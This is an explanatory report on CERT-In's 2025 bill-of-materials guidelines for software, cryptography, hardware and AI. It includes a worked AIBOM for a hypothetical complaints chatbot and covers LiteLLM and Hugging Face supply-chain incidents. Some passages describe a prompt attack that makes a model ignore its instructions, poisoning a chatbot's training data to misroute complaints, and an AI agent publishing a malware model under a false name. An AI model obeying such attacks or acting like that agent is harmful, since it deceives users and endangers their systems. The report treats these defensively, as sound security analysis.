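# India's CERT-In guidelines on bills of materials for AI, software, cryptography and hardware (2025)

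## What CERT-In issued, and its own example of a software purchase

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is India's national agency for cybersecurity incidents. It operates under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and its mandate comes from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. According to a circular from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), CERT-In collects and analyses information on incidents, issues forecasts and alerts, takes emergency measures and coordinates the response to attacks. It also writes guidelines, and since 2024 some of these have covered bills of materials.

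A bill of materials is a structured list of what goes into a product. The idea comes from manufacturing, and the law firm AZB & Partners, in *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), defines it in those terms, as a list of all the components, materials and instructions that a maker needs. Its use in security is narrower. Programmers assemble most software from parts that other people wrote, and when somebody finds a flaw in one of those parts, every organisation that runs it needs to know quickly. In December 2021, a flaw was found in Log4j, a small library that Java programs use to keep logs. It scored 10.0 for severity, the top of the scale, and Log4j was buried in products whose owners had never heard of it. Organisations with a list of components could search it, while the others had to check their systems one by one or wait for their suppliers to tell them.

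CERT-In published version 1.0, *Technical Guidelines on Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2024), on 3 October 2024. It covered only software. Version 2.0, *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025), is dated 9 July 2025. It keeps the seven chapters on software and adds three: one on the Cryptographic Bill of Materials (CBOM) and the Quantum Bill of Materials (QBOM), one on hardware (HBOM), and one on AI systems, whose bill of materials (AIBOM) has 19 fields of its own. Version 2.0 was still current on 20 November 2026, when the menu on CERT-In's *Advisories* page listed it and no later version.

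The software chapters are the place to start because CERT-In reuses most of what they set out for the other lists, including the file formats, the statements about vulnerabilities, and the advice that a buyer should keep its own copy.

### GovInsights buys an application

CERT-In explains the Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) through an invented purchase. A government organisation, GovInsights, hires the company TechGenius to build a data analytics application, DataAnalyzer. TechGenius gets several parts from other companies. MessageMaster supplies Postfix, which handles email, and the Twilio SDK, a kit for sending text messages. DataVault supplies the database, PostgreSQL. ServerSolutions supplies the web server, Apache Tomcat, which contains many open-source libraries. The software from these three suppliers is real, though the suppliers themselves are fictional, as are GovInsights and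 TechGenius.

In CERT-In's example, only ServerSolutions provides an SBOM. DataVault never made one, and MessageMaster did not make one available, so TechGenius has to write both, in addition to the one it must give GovInsights for DataAnalyzer.

These SBOMs differ in depth. A top-level SBOM lists the components a product uses directly, their versions and how they interact. A transitive SBOM adds the components that those depend on. A delivery SBOM describes everything in one release or delivery package, and a complete SBOM describes every part and dependency in the whole system. CERT-In also has an "n-level" SBOM, which covers as many tiers as its author chooses, but the example doesn't use it.

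| Software | Supplier | Who writes the SBOM | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataAnalyzer | TechGenius | TechGenius, for GovInsights | Complete |
| PostgreSQL | DataVault | TechGenius | Top-level |
| Apache Tomcat | ServerSolutions | ServerSolutions, for TechGenius | Delivery |
| Postfix and Twilio SDK | MessageMaster | TechGenius | Transitive |

CERT-In thinks a component's creator should ideally write its SBOM. In half the rows of its own example, the buyer writes it instead. That is probably realistic, but TechGenius must give GovInsights a complete SBOM and has only a top-level one for PostgreSQL. Anything below that level will be missing from the "complete" SBOM too, unless TechGenius looks for it. TechGenius may well need what CERT-In calls an "analyzed" SBOM, which is made by inspecting finished software, though such an inspection finds only what the tool can recognise. The honest course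 would be to record that nobody has looked any deeper. CERT-In says an organisation's SBOM procedure should cover "known unknowns", which seems the natural place for such a note, though it never defines the term.

The guidelines also give somewhat conflicting advice on what the customer should receive. CERT-In advises suppliers to keep the complete SBOM in-house and give customers a tailored one without sensitive details, because a full list of components could help someone steal data or designs. Elsewhere it asks for a complete SBOM with all software supplied to government, public-sector and essential-service bodies. The request about government is more specific, so TechGenius should expect to hand over the full list. It can still protect itself by controlling who reads the list. CERT-In recommends a public version without sensitive information and a private version, which includes vulnerabilities,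 for authorised readers.

GovInsights should specify in its purchase order or contract what the SBOM must contain and when and how it must be delivered. After delivery, GovInsights should build an internal SBOM from the one it received, add an author's name and a timestamp, and update it whenever it applies a patch. TechGenius should produce a separate SBOM for each version of the software.

### The 21 fields

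For every component, an SBOM has 21 fields. CERT-In gives them as one long list, but they serve five fairly distinct purposes.

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identifying the component | Name, version, description, unique identifier |
| Tracing its source and the right to use it | Supplier, origin, licence, usage restrictions |
| Judging risk and planning upkeep | Dependencies, vulnerabilities, patch status, release date, end-of-life date, criticality |
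| Checking and handling the files | Checksums or hashes, executable property, archive property, structured property |
| Keeping track of the record itself | Author of the SBOM data, timestamp, comments or notes |

A checksum or hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the string changes, so a buyer can detect tampering by computing the string from the file they received and comparing it with the one listed. The three "property" fields record whether a component can run as a program, whether it comes as a compressed archive, and whether its data has an organised format.

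The unique identifier combines the supplier, component name, version and technical setting in one line. For Tomcat, it is `pkg:supplier/ApacheSoftwareFoundation/ApacheTomcat@9.0.71?arch=x86_64&os=linux#server/webapps`. CERT-In introduces it to deal with changes of name. If a new owner took over Tomcat and rebranded it "TomcatX", a department watching for security notices about Tomcat could miss a patch it needs. But the identifier contains the supplier's and product's names, so it has to change when they do. The other half of CERT-In's advice, to keep a link from the old entry to the new one, is what protects the department.

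### The mistakes in the sample record

CERT-In then fills in the fields for Tomcat, PostgreSQL, Postfix and the Twilio SDK to show readers a finished record. The Tomcat column is wrong from the licence row to the comments row. Somebody seems to have entered the supplier's name twice, which pushed each later entry down one row.

| Field | Entry for Tomcat | Field where the entry belongs |
|---|---|---|
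| Licence | Apache Software Foundation | Supplier |
| Origin | Apache License 2.0 | Licence |
| Dependencies | Open-source community | Origin |
| Vulnerabilities | Java Runtime Environment (JRE) | Dependencies |
| Patch status | None reported | Vulnerabilities |
| Release date | Up to date | Patch status |
| End-of-life date | March 22, 2021 | Release date |
| Criticality | March 22, 2025 | End-of-life date |
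| Usage restrictions | High | Criticality |

The misalignment continues through the checksum and hash rows, so a hash appears in the comments row and any comment originally entered for Tomcat is lost. A person can work out what happened, but a program that read the column literally would list the Java Runtime Environment as a vulnerability and record Tomcat's release date as the date its support ended.

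The version numbers are a more serious problem, because nothing about them looks odd. All four disagree with the version inside the component's own identifier:

| Component | Version field | Version in the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Tomcat | 9.0.41 | 9.0.71 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Postfix | 3.5.6 | 3.6.2 |
| Twilio SDK | 7.17.0 | 1.20.0 |

Security notices usually apply to particular versions. If a flaw affected Tomcat 9.0.41 and the makers had fixed it by 9.0.71, GovInsights could find either the flawed version or the fixed one in this record, depending on which field it searched.

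The sample has smaller faults too. It leaves out the author and timestamp fields. Its "SHA-256" hashes have 32 digits instead of 64, so they could never match a file. The Twilio identifier lacks its opening "pkg:". The sample lists the dependencies of Postfix and the Twilio SDK as "None", although the SBOM for those two is supposed to be the transitive kind, which should follow dependencies. It also names the original makers, such as the Apache Software Foundation, as the suppliers, and omits ServerSolutions, DataVault and MessageMaster, the companies TechGenius would contact.

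CERT-In printed the same faulty table in version 1.0 and did not correct the mistakes when it revised the guidelines. One table can't show how often real SBOMs contain errors, but it is a fair example of what happens when people fill in a grid of 20 rows and four columns by hand and then copy it forward. Simple software would have caught most of the mistakes by checking that a date field holds a date, that a SHA-256 hash has 64 digits, and that two statements of the same version agree. CERT-In itself recommends generating SBOMs automatically. Such checks can reject "Up to date" as a release date, but they can't detect a false "None" under dependencies, because "None" is a valid entry and a person or tool would have to examine the software to know that it is wrong.

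Records also go out of date. The end-of-life date that belongs in Tomcat's row is 22 March 2025. That date was still in the future when version 1.0 came out, but it had passed more than three months before CERT-In reprinted the table in version 2.0.

### File formats and vulnerability statements

Automatic checks need a file that programs can read. CERT-In names two formats for SBOMs that go to government and public-sector bodies, Software Package Data eXchange (SPDX) and CycloneDX, and lets the supplier choose between them. Both specify where each piece of information goes and what it is called, so TechGenius can produce a file with one tool and GovInsights can load it into another. SPDX also provides standard short codes for licences and operators for combining them, such as "WITH", which attaches an exception to a licence. CERT-In recommends such codes because a large application may contain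 components under many licences, some of which conflict. A file can follow either format correctly and still contain errors, for example if TechGenius enters the wrong version of Tomcat.

An SBOM also cannot settle whether a flaw matters. Suppose that researchers find a vulnerability in one of the libraries inside Tomcat. GovInsights searches its SBOM and finds the library there. DataAnalyzer may be open to attack, or it may never use the faulty part of the library, and GovInsights has no easy way to tell. TechGenius knows the code, so CERT-In expects it to issue a statement called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), with one of four statuses:

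- **Not affected:** GovInsights need do nothing about this vulnerability.
- **Affected:** GovInsights should take the action that TechGenius recommends.
- **Fixed:** the listed versions of the product contain a repair.
- **Under investigation:** TechGenius does not know yet and will report later.

A longer advisory follows the VEX in another standard format, the Common Security Advisory Framework. It describes the flaw and gives the affected versions, a severity score and the steps to take. GovInsights can then match these documents against its SBOM and deal with the urgent cases first.

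CERT-In illustrates the sequence with Log4j. By its account, the library's maintainers published a VEX within a week of the vulnerability's discovery and a full advisory after about three weeks. CERT-In gives the status in that VEX as "Exploitable", which is not one of the four statuses it defines. The nearest match is "Affected", and a program built around the four statuses might well reject "Exploitable". CERT-In sets no deadline for a VEX, so a buyer that wants an answer within days should put that in the contract.

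### Cryptography, quantum technology and hardware

The CBOM lists the cryptography that a system uses, under four headings. The information CERT-In asks for about an algorithm includes its name, basic function (signing, for instance), mode of operation and an international reference number. A key's entry gives its identifier, size, state and dates of creation and activation. The main fields for a protocol are its version and the sets of algorithms it supports. A certificate's entry covers its subject, issuer, validity dates, signature algorithm and public key. In October 2026, CERT-In warned of a compromise involving eight certificate authorities linked to the company eMudhra, as Kumar (2026) reported in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*. An organisation with a CBOM could have searched its issuer fields for the eight names.

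One algorithm field records the "classical security level", which is the algorithm's strength against ordinary computers (128 bits for AES-128, for example). No field records strength against quantum computers, so users have to infer it from the algorithm's name. This is an odd gap, because CERT-In promotes the list as a tool for moving to quantum-safe cryptography. CERT-In does name the main families at risk, which are RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography, Diffie-Hellman and DSA.

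The QBOM has 11 elements. Ten mostly describe a quantum device: model name, version, vendor and origin, licence, communication protocol, hardware, software dependencies, environmental impact, vulnerabilities and a digital signature. The other, "cryptographic asset", brings in the CBOM fields. For a department with no quantum computer, the contract terms in the same chapter matter more. Service providers must document all their cryptography and report each quarter on their migration, with a top executive vouching for the report. They must also demonstrate quantum-safe alternatives before a contract comes up for renewal, and they face penalties for non-compliance. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. This is a reason to keep such an inventory, because an organisation needs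 a list of its algorithms to check whether it uses the affected ones when the names come out.

CERT-In's table of minimum elements for an HBOM has 20 rows. Eleven describe the product, from its serial number to its warranty, and nine describe its components, including the manufacturing process of a chip. In recommendation 10.4.1.4, CERT-In says that an HBOM for a government or public-sector body must also include the firmware version, a criticality rating and associated vulnerabilities, but the table has no row for any of these. A vendor that worked from the table alone could sell GovInsights a router and state its voltage and warranty terms but leave out its firmware version, which a security team would look up first when a flaw in that router became public.

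## The 19 AIBOM fields, filled in for a government chatbot

CERT-In defines an Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials (AIBOM) as a comprehensive list of what goes into building, training and deploying AI models. The list includes hardware such as servers, sensors and graphics processors (GPUs); software such as models, frameworks and development tools; and data sources. An SBOM for the same product would cover only the software and leave out the training data, which shapes what a model does far more than the code that runs it.

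CERT-In expects an AIBOM to bring four benefits. For security, an organisation can find weak components before an attacker does and identify compromised ones faster during an attack. For risk management, it can see what the system depends on and where it might fail. For compliance, it can show that the system follows privacy law and other rules. These three are reasonable uses for an inventory. The fourth benefit is transparency, but CERT-In goes too far in expecting an AIBOM to help people understand how the AI makes decisions. A list of data and algorithms can show where a model came from, but nobody could use it to work out why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

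### A complaints chatbot built on Sarvam-30B

This purchase is invented, but the base model is real. A state department wants a chatbot that takes complaints about water, roads and street lights and sends each one to the right office. It hires an integrator, a company that builds systems from other companies' parts. The integrator starts with Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it within the terms of its licence. The Indian startup Sarvam AI announced the release on 6 March 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). The integrator fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on 60,000 of the department's old complaints, names the result Complaints-30B and installs it on the department's server.

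Developers usually describe a model in a document called a model card. The last column below compares each field with *sarvam-30b-gguf*, Sarvam AI's card for a compressed version of Sarvam-30B.

| Group | Field | Entry for the chatbot | Where it comes from | On the card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name | Complaints-30B | Integrator | Base model only |
| | Model version | 1.0 | Integrator | No |
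| | Model type | Text generation | Hugging Face page | Yes |
| | Model developer | Integrator; Sarvam AI for the base model | Integrator, card | Base model only |
| | Licensing | Apache 2.0 for the base model; contract terms for the rest | Licence, contract | Base model only |
| Composition | Software dependencies | Linux, vLLM, Transformers and Sarvam AI's own model code, with versions | Integrator's server records | Partly, without versions |
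| | ML models and algorithms | Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model; supervised fine-tuning | Card, integrator | Base model only |
| | Hardware | Server with two Nvidia L40S GPUs | Integrator | No |
| Data | Data source | Web, code, mathematics, multilingual and synthetic text; the department's complaints | Sarvam AI's blog post, department | No |
| | Data sets | Base model: not disclosed. Fine-tuning: 60,000 complaints, 2021–2025 | Department | No |
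| Use | Performance metrics | Base model: 76.8 on MILU. Chatbot: F1 of 0.86 on water complaints | Card, integrator's test | Base model only |
| | Input | Text in Hindi, Marathi or English | Contract | Partly |
| | Output | A written reply and the name of an office | Contract | Partly |
| | Intended usage | Taking complaints and sending them to the right office | Contract | Only in general terms |
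| | Out-of-scope usage | Emergencies, legal advice, deciding a complaint | Department | No |
| Risk | Security requirements | Encrypted storage and connections; staff log-ins | Department's security team | No |
| | Vulnerabilities | Known flaws in the software; results of attack tests | Vulnerability databases, integrator | No |
| | Attestations | Integrator's signatures on the model and the AIBOM | Integrator | No |
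| | Environmental impact | Fine-tuning: 16 kWh. Base model: not disclosed | Integrator's records | No |

The card has no information for nine of the 19 fields. The integrator and the department can fill in most of those, since they choose the server and the security controls and decide which uses to rule out. Only Sarvam AI knows which data sets it used and how much electricity the original training took.

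### Which model, exactly?

CERT-In describes the model's name as a unique identifier, but model names are rarely unique. Sarvam AI offers both the full model and the compressed one under the name Sarvam-30B, and the card gives no version number. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends the commit hash, a string that identifies one exact state of an online repository. The integrator should therefore record the commit hash of the copy it downloaded from Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish models.

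The choice of copy also affects other fields. The full model takes up 59.92 GB, according to its record on AIKosh, the Indian government's repository of AI models (Sarvam AI, *sarvam-30B*, 2026). An L40S has 48 GB of memory, so the chatbot needs two, while the compressed model would fit on one. Compression can also make a model slightly less accurate. The compressed version's card lists many test scores, but not which version they came from.

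Software dependencies are easier to list, but an integrator could miss some. The page for the full model, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b*, has a "custom_code" tag, which means the download includes its own program files as well as parameters. Listing only the well-known libraries would leave those files out.

CERT-In is also unclear about what an AIBOM describes. It defines an AIBOM as a list for AI models, but then asks for one with every AI system, and most of the 19 fields are written for a single model. If the department later lets people phone the chatbot, it will need a second model to turn speech into text, with its own developer, licence and training data. CERT-In doesn't explain how to record this model. A second set of entries would be sensible, and both file formats allow it.

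### Training data that the developer has not disclosed

The two data fields require different amounts of detail. "Data Source" requires only the origin of the data, for example public, proprietary or synthetic. The integrator can fill it in from Sarvam AI's blog post *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Sarvam AI trained Sarvam-30B on 16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code, web pages, specialised texts, mathematics and multilingual material, and generated synthetic data in every category. "Data Sets" requires names, versions, formats and limitations. The post doesn't name any of the data sets, and Sarvam AI has no contract with the department that would oblige it to name them.

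CERT-In gives no advice on what to write in that case. The government's own repository, AIKosh, seems to allow gaps, since about half of the metadata entries in its Sarvam AI record read "N.A." The file formats help only a little. For licences, SPDX (2024) defines a "no assertion" value, but it covers an author who tried and failed to find the answer, one who never tried, and one who chose to withhold it, and a buyer would treat those cases very differently. The integrator would do better to write "not disclosed by Sarvam AI" and the date on which it asked.

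The 60,000 complaints are easier to describe but need more care, because they originally contained names, addresses and phone numbers. The entry should explain how the integrator removed these details. It should also state the data's limitations. For example, if most of the complaints came from two large cities, the chatbot may misunderstand people who write from villages.

### Accuracy scores for a text generator

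CERT-In gives accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score as examples of performance metrics. These suit a model that sorts things into categories, which is half of what the chatbot does. Suppose the integrator tests the chatbot on 1,000 complaints, 200 of which concern water. The chatbot sends 220 to the water office, and 180 of those belong there.

- Precision, the share of complaints sent to the water office that belong there, is 180/220, or 0.82.
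- Recall, the share of water complaints that reach the water office, is 180/200, or 0.90.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall), which gives 0.86.

The chatbot also writes replies, which have no single correct wording, so a person or another model has to judge them. For its own test of Indian languages, Sarvam AI wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages and had Google's Gemini 3 compare competing models' answers in pairs. Sarvam-30B won 89% of its comparisons on average. That figure means little in an AIBOM unless the entry also gives the judge, the rival models and the subjects tested. The subjects here were general chat, science, mathematics and coding, none of which is much like a complaint about a broken water pipe.

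The choice of test also affects how the model compares with others. In the card, Sarvam AI claims state-of-the-art performance in Indian languages for a model of this size. But on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, the company reports 76.8 for Sarvam-30B and 82.6 for Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model of about the same size.

Copying published scores can introduce errors. For the AIME 25 mathematics contest, the table in the blog post lists Sarvam-30B's score as 80.0, but the text of the same post and the model card list it as 88.3. The CycloneDX guide has a similar error in its sample entry for a general-knowledge test, where the score is 58.2 but the confidence interval, 94.28 to 95.72, doesn't include it. The integrator should run its own tests on Complaints-30B and treat published scores as background.

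### Energy use

According to CycloneDX, most developers do not disclose the cost of training their models. Sarvam AI's model card has no energy figure. *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual India*, an article on the news site CIOL, names the data-centre company Yotta as a training partner, so the integrator can also ask Yotta.

It could also estimate the energy used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. Sarvam-30B uses about 2.4 billion parameters for each token, so training on 16 trillion tokens would take 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²³ calculations. If each GPU managed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and drew one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, training would have taken about 210,000 GPU-hours and 210 megawatt-hours. This could easily be wrong by a factor of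 two, and it leaves out failed runs and the energy used to generate synthetic data. But CERT-In asks for the "potential" impact, which seems to allow an estimate if the integrator labels it as one.

Without the estimate, the entry would contain only the integrator's own 16 kWh (eight GPUs for two hours), which is less than 0.01% of the likely total.

### Putting the fields into CycloneDX or SPDX

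CERT-In names the same two formats for AIBOMs as for SBOMs, but its AI chapter doesn't specify a version. It should, because older versions have no proper place for many of these fields. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5, and SPDX added its AI and dataset profiles (groups of fields for one subject) in version 3.0. The current CycloneDX is 1.7, which became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The current SPDX is 3.0.1. A release candidate for 3.1 from January 2026 changes both the AI and dataset profiles, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026). As of September, SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final version.

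| CERT-In's field | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | `version` | `packageVersion` |
| Model developer | `manufacturer` | `originatedBy` |
| Data sets | `datasets`, with links to separate data components | A separate `DatasetPackage` |
| Performance metrics | `performanceMetrics` | `metric` |
| Input and output | `inputs` and `outputs` | No dedicated field |
| Intended usage | `useCases` | `informationAboutApplication` (free text) |
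| Out-of-scope usage | `technicalLimitations` is the nearest | `limitation` is the nearest |
| Environmental impact | `energyConsumptions` | `energyConsumption` |

In CycloneDX, the start of the chatbot's entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Complaints-30B",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "sarvamai/sarvam-30b" }
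    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-generation",
      "inputs": [{ "format": "string" }],
      "outputs": [{ "format": "string" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The layout follows CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, which puts inputs and outputs inside `modelParameters`. An example in the longer CycloneDX guide puts them one level higher, so an integrator should run its file through a validator before sending it.

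An SPDX file can be valid even if it gives only the model's name, version, supplier, licence and a few other basics, and nothing about how the model works. SPDX's AI profile adds 15 fields, including those for metrics, training and energy, but all are optional. SPDX is stricter about data sets, requiring an originator, a build date, a release date and a download location. The integrator doesn't have all of these for Sarvam AI's data, so it would have to describe that data in a free-text field instead, such as SPDX's *informationAboutTraining*.

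The word "attestation" is likely to cause mistakes because CERT-In and CycloneDX use it differently. CERT-In uses it for a digital signature on the model or the AIBOM. In CycloneDX, an attestation is a statement, backed by evidence, that a product meets some requirement, and signatures go elsewhere in the file. A signature shows who issued the AIBOM and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entries were right in the first place.

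### After delivery

As with an SBOM, CERT-In recommends that the department keep an internal copy of the AIBOM. Its security team should check this copy against vulnerability databases and CERT-In's own alerts. The copy is also a good place to add what the integrator wouldn't know, such as which office is responsible for the chatbot and whom to call if it must be switched off.

Suppose after six months the integrator adds 15,000 new complaints and trains the model again. CERT-In asks for an updated AIBOM whenever a model changes. The version, data sets, scores and energy use all need new entries, and the integrator has to sign the new model because the old signature won't match. The integrator also needs to repeat the attack tests, since further training can weaken the effects of earlier safety training. The name, licence and hardware stay the same.

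The department should also keep the old AIBOM. If someone disputes a reply from March, the department will need to know which version produced it. CERT-In calls a model's history its lineage and recommends recording versions, retraining and other modifications. It also suggests including scripts, settings and model weights (the trained parameters) so that others can reproduce the results. The weights are about 60 GB, so a link to a stored copy would be more practical.

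Lineage also includes the models that a model was built from. Sarvam AI trained Sarvam-30B from scratch, so the chatbot has one ancestor. If the integrator had chosen Sarvam-M, an earlier model from May 2025, the chatbot would have two, because Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on Mistral-Small, according to NVIDIA's model card (2025). A department that heard of a flaw in Mistral-Small could then find the chatbot in its records only if somebody had listed both ancestors. CERT-In's table has no row for a parent model, so the integrator has to put it under "ML Models and Algorithms". CycloneDX has an `ancestors` list for it.

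### What "affected" and "fixed" mean for a model

CERT-In expects a VEX for flaws in AI products too, with the same four statuses as for ordinary software. For this chatbot, the integrator would issue it, even if the flaw came from Sarvam AI. SPDX uses the same statuses, but CycloneDX uses "exploitable" for affected, "resolved" for fixed and "in triage" for under investigation. The stray "Exploitable" in CERT-In's Log4j example may have come from CycloneDX.

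The integrator can handle a flaw in vLLM, the program that runs the model, like any other software flaw. The flaw will probably have a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes Sarvam-30B ignore its instructions. Such a weakness often won't get a CVE number, because CVE entries mostly describe faulty code. The integrator can still record it in the vulnerabilities field, which allows for "weaknesses" without one. The CycloneDX guide puts such attacks under "ethical considerations", where a security team searching for vulnerabilities could easily miss them.

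The status "affected" is also harder to establish for a model. A program either contains a faulty function or doesn't, but the same attack on a model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the attack works 40 times in 100 on Sarvam-30B and 3 times in 100 on Complaints-30B. Both are affected, because an attacker can keep trying. Even if all 100 attempts on Complaints-30B failed, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 3% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of attempts). A useful VEX would therefore give the test, the number of attempts and the result along with the status.

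Whether a flaw is "fixed" depends on which product the VEX covers. If the integrator added a filter that blocks the attack before it reaches the model, the chatbot would be fixed, at least against the wordings the filter recognises. Complaints-30B itself would still be affected, and open to attack in any other product without the filter. The VEX should specify whether it covers the chatbot or the model.

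Some flaws can be fixed only by fine-tuning the model again. For example, the integrator might have missed a few phone numbers when it cleaned the complaints, and the chatbot might have repeated one to a stranger. A filter could block anything that looks like a phone number, but the numbers would still be in the model. To remove them, the integrator would have to delete them from the complaints, fine-tune the original Sarvam-30B again and issue a new version with a new AIBOM. It should then rerun its earlier attack tests, because the new version may have regained a weakness that an older VEX lists as fixed.

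## What an AIBOM shows when an AI component has been tampered with

In 2026, attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. If the integrator had used LiteLLM to connect the complaints chatbot to its model, the department would have needed to know each time whether it had installed the bad version and, if so, what to do next. An AIBOM can help a good deal with finding the bad version, but it is not much help in deciding what to do next.

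### LiteLLM in March and October

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, version 1.82.7 appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python libraries. Version 1.82.8 soon followed. Both contained malware that collected passwords and access keys. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware about an hour later because it accidentally crashed their system. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads and 13 reports from worried users.

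Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, gives about 40 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and the times in Integrity360's account imply almost three hours. A department that had installed LiteLLM 90 minutes after the upload and trusted the shortest figure would have wrongly concluded that it was unaffected.

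Version numbers are a safer guide than times. They would go in the AIBOM's "Software Dependencies" field, but CERT-In describes that field as covering all the software needed to run the model and doesn't mention versions, although it does ask for them in the matching SBOM field. An integrator could satisfy the AIBOM wording by listing "LiteLLM" without a version, and the department would learn only that it might be affected.

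Even a version number helps only if it matches the version installed on the server. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations didn't specify a version and so received the newest one. An AIBOM written in February could correctly list an older, clean version, but the server could still have fetched 1.82.8 during a routine rebuild on 24 March.

Whether users were affected also depended on where their copy came from. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, repeats LiteLLM's statement that users of its official Docker image (a ready-made package containing a program and everything it needs) were not affected. That image used fixed versions of its components. But LiteLLM says the malicious version 1.107.0 went out on 21 October through both PyPI and the company's Docker registry, and that customers on a separate, private enterprise release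 were not affected. None of the 19 fields records where a piece of software came from.

Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the October version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The cause was a master key in a configuration file that LiteLLM mistakenly published in May. LiteLLM removed the file but never revoked the key. No inventory of the chatbot could have revealed that. The March attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. Trivy isn't a component of LiteLLM, so a list of LiteLLM's components would have no reason to include it.

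A digital signature would not have helped in October either, because LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. The signatures in an AIBOM's "Attestations" field have the same limit, because an attacker who controls the signing system can produce a valid signature for a malicious file.

### "Not affected" and "fixed" when the flaw is malware

A supplier can normally declare a product "not affected" in a VEX if the product never runs the faulty code. That reasoning would have failed in October because, according to Martin, Microsoft found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program in use had nothing to do with LiteLLM. The integrator would have had to check whether the package was on the machine, even if the chatbot didn't use it.

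In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python library. LiteLLM announced that its product was not affected because it neither installs nor imports that library. This is a sound "not affected" statement, and a buyer would want a complete list of dependencies as evidence for it.

"Fixed" is misleading too, because upgrading replaces the bad version but doesn't recover stolen passwords. In October the attacker was trying out stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key that the computer could reach. If the integrator upgraded the next morning and updated the AIBOM, the new record would show only the clean version. To see that the bad version had been installed, the department would need the previous AIBOM or, better, the server's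 installation logs. An AIBOM for the chatbot also doesn't cover the integrator's laptops, where a programmer may have tested the bad version on a machine that held the keys to the department's server.

A "cooldown" would have prevented more harm than any inventory. PyPI recommends that organisations set their tools to ignore releases less than, say, three days old, with exceptions for security fixes. PyPI removed the bad versions within hours both times, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The department could require a cooldown in the contract. To check that the integrator followed it, the department would need each component's release date, which CERT-In includes in its SBOM but not in its AIBOM.

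### Altered and fake models on Hugging Face

Models can also carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, reports the results of a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face blocked all five, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

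The five repositories are about one in 650,000. That is somewhat reassuring, but a scan finds only what its author knows how to look for. All five were advertised as "uncensored", and a government department should have no reason to install such a model.

Two of the models changed after people had begun downloading them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates the change to 26 November. Earlier copies contained the malware in dormant form, and the update activated it. The models kept their names, so two organisations could have had the same "Model Name" entry in their AIBOMs but different files. A commit hash or a file hash would have told the copies apart.

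The attacker changed the chat template, a short script stored in the model file that arranges each prompt before the model processes it. A hash of the trained parameters alone would not have changed, so the integrator should hash the whole file. Even then, an organisation that recorded the hash of a copy containing dormant malware would keep getting a match, because the file had not changed since it was hashed.

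In a second case, an AI agent published a model on 24 November under a false name, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which sounds like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and no trained parameters, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Researchers at the security company JFrog found it, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. A careless integrator could have entered the model's name, type and licence in an AIBOM that looked respectable. The most useful field would have been "Model Developer", provided that the integrator entered the brand-new account that uploaded the files instead of "Meta".

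### False entries in the training data

A contaminated data set would be harder to trace than a bad library. If someone added 300 false complaints to the chatbot's 60,000, so that it learned to send complaints about one building contractor to the wrong office, the entries under "Data Sets" could stay the same.

A hash would help reveal the tampering if someone added the false complaints after the department handed over the file. The department could hash the file before handing it over, the integrator could record the hash of the file it trained on, and the two would differ. But if the culprit had sent in the same 300 complaints through the department's public form, a few at a time over the previous year, the hashes would match. Somebody would then have to notice the pattern in the data or test the finished chatbot with complaints about that contractor.

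### What CERT-In left out

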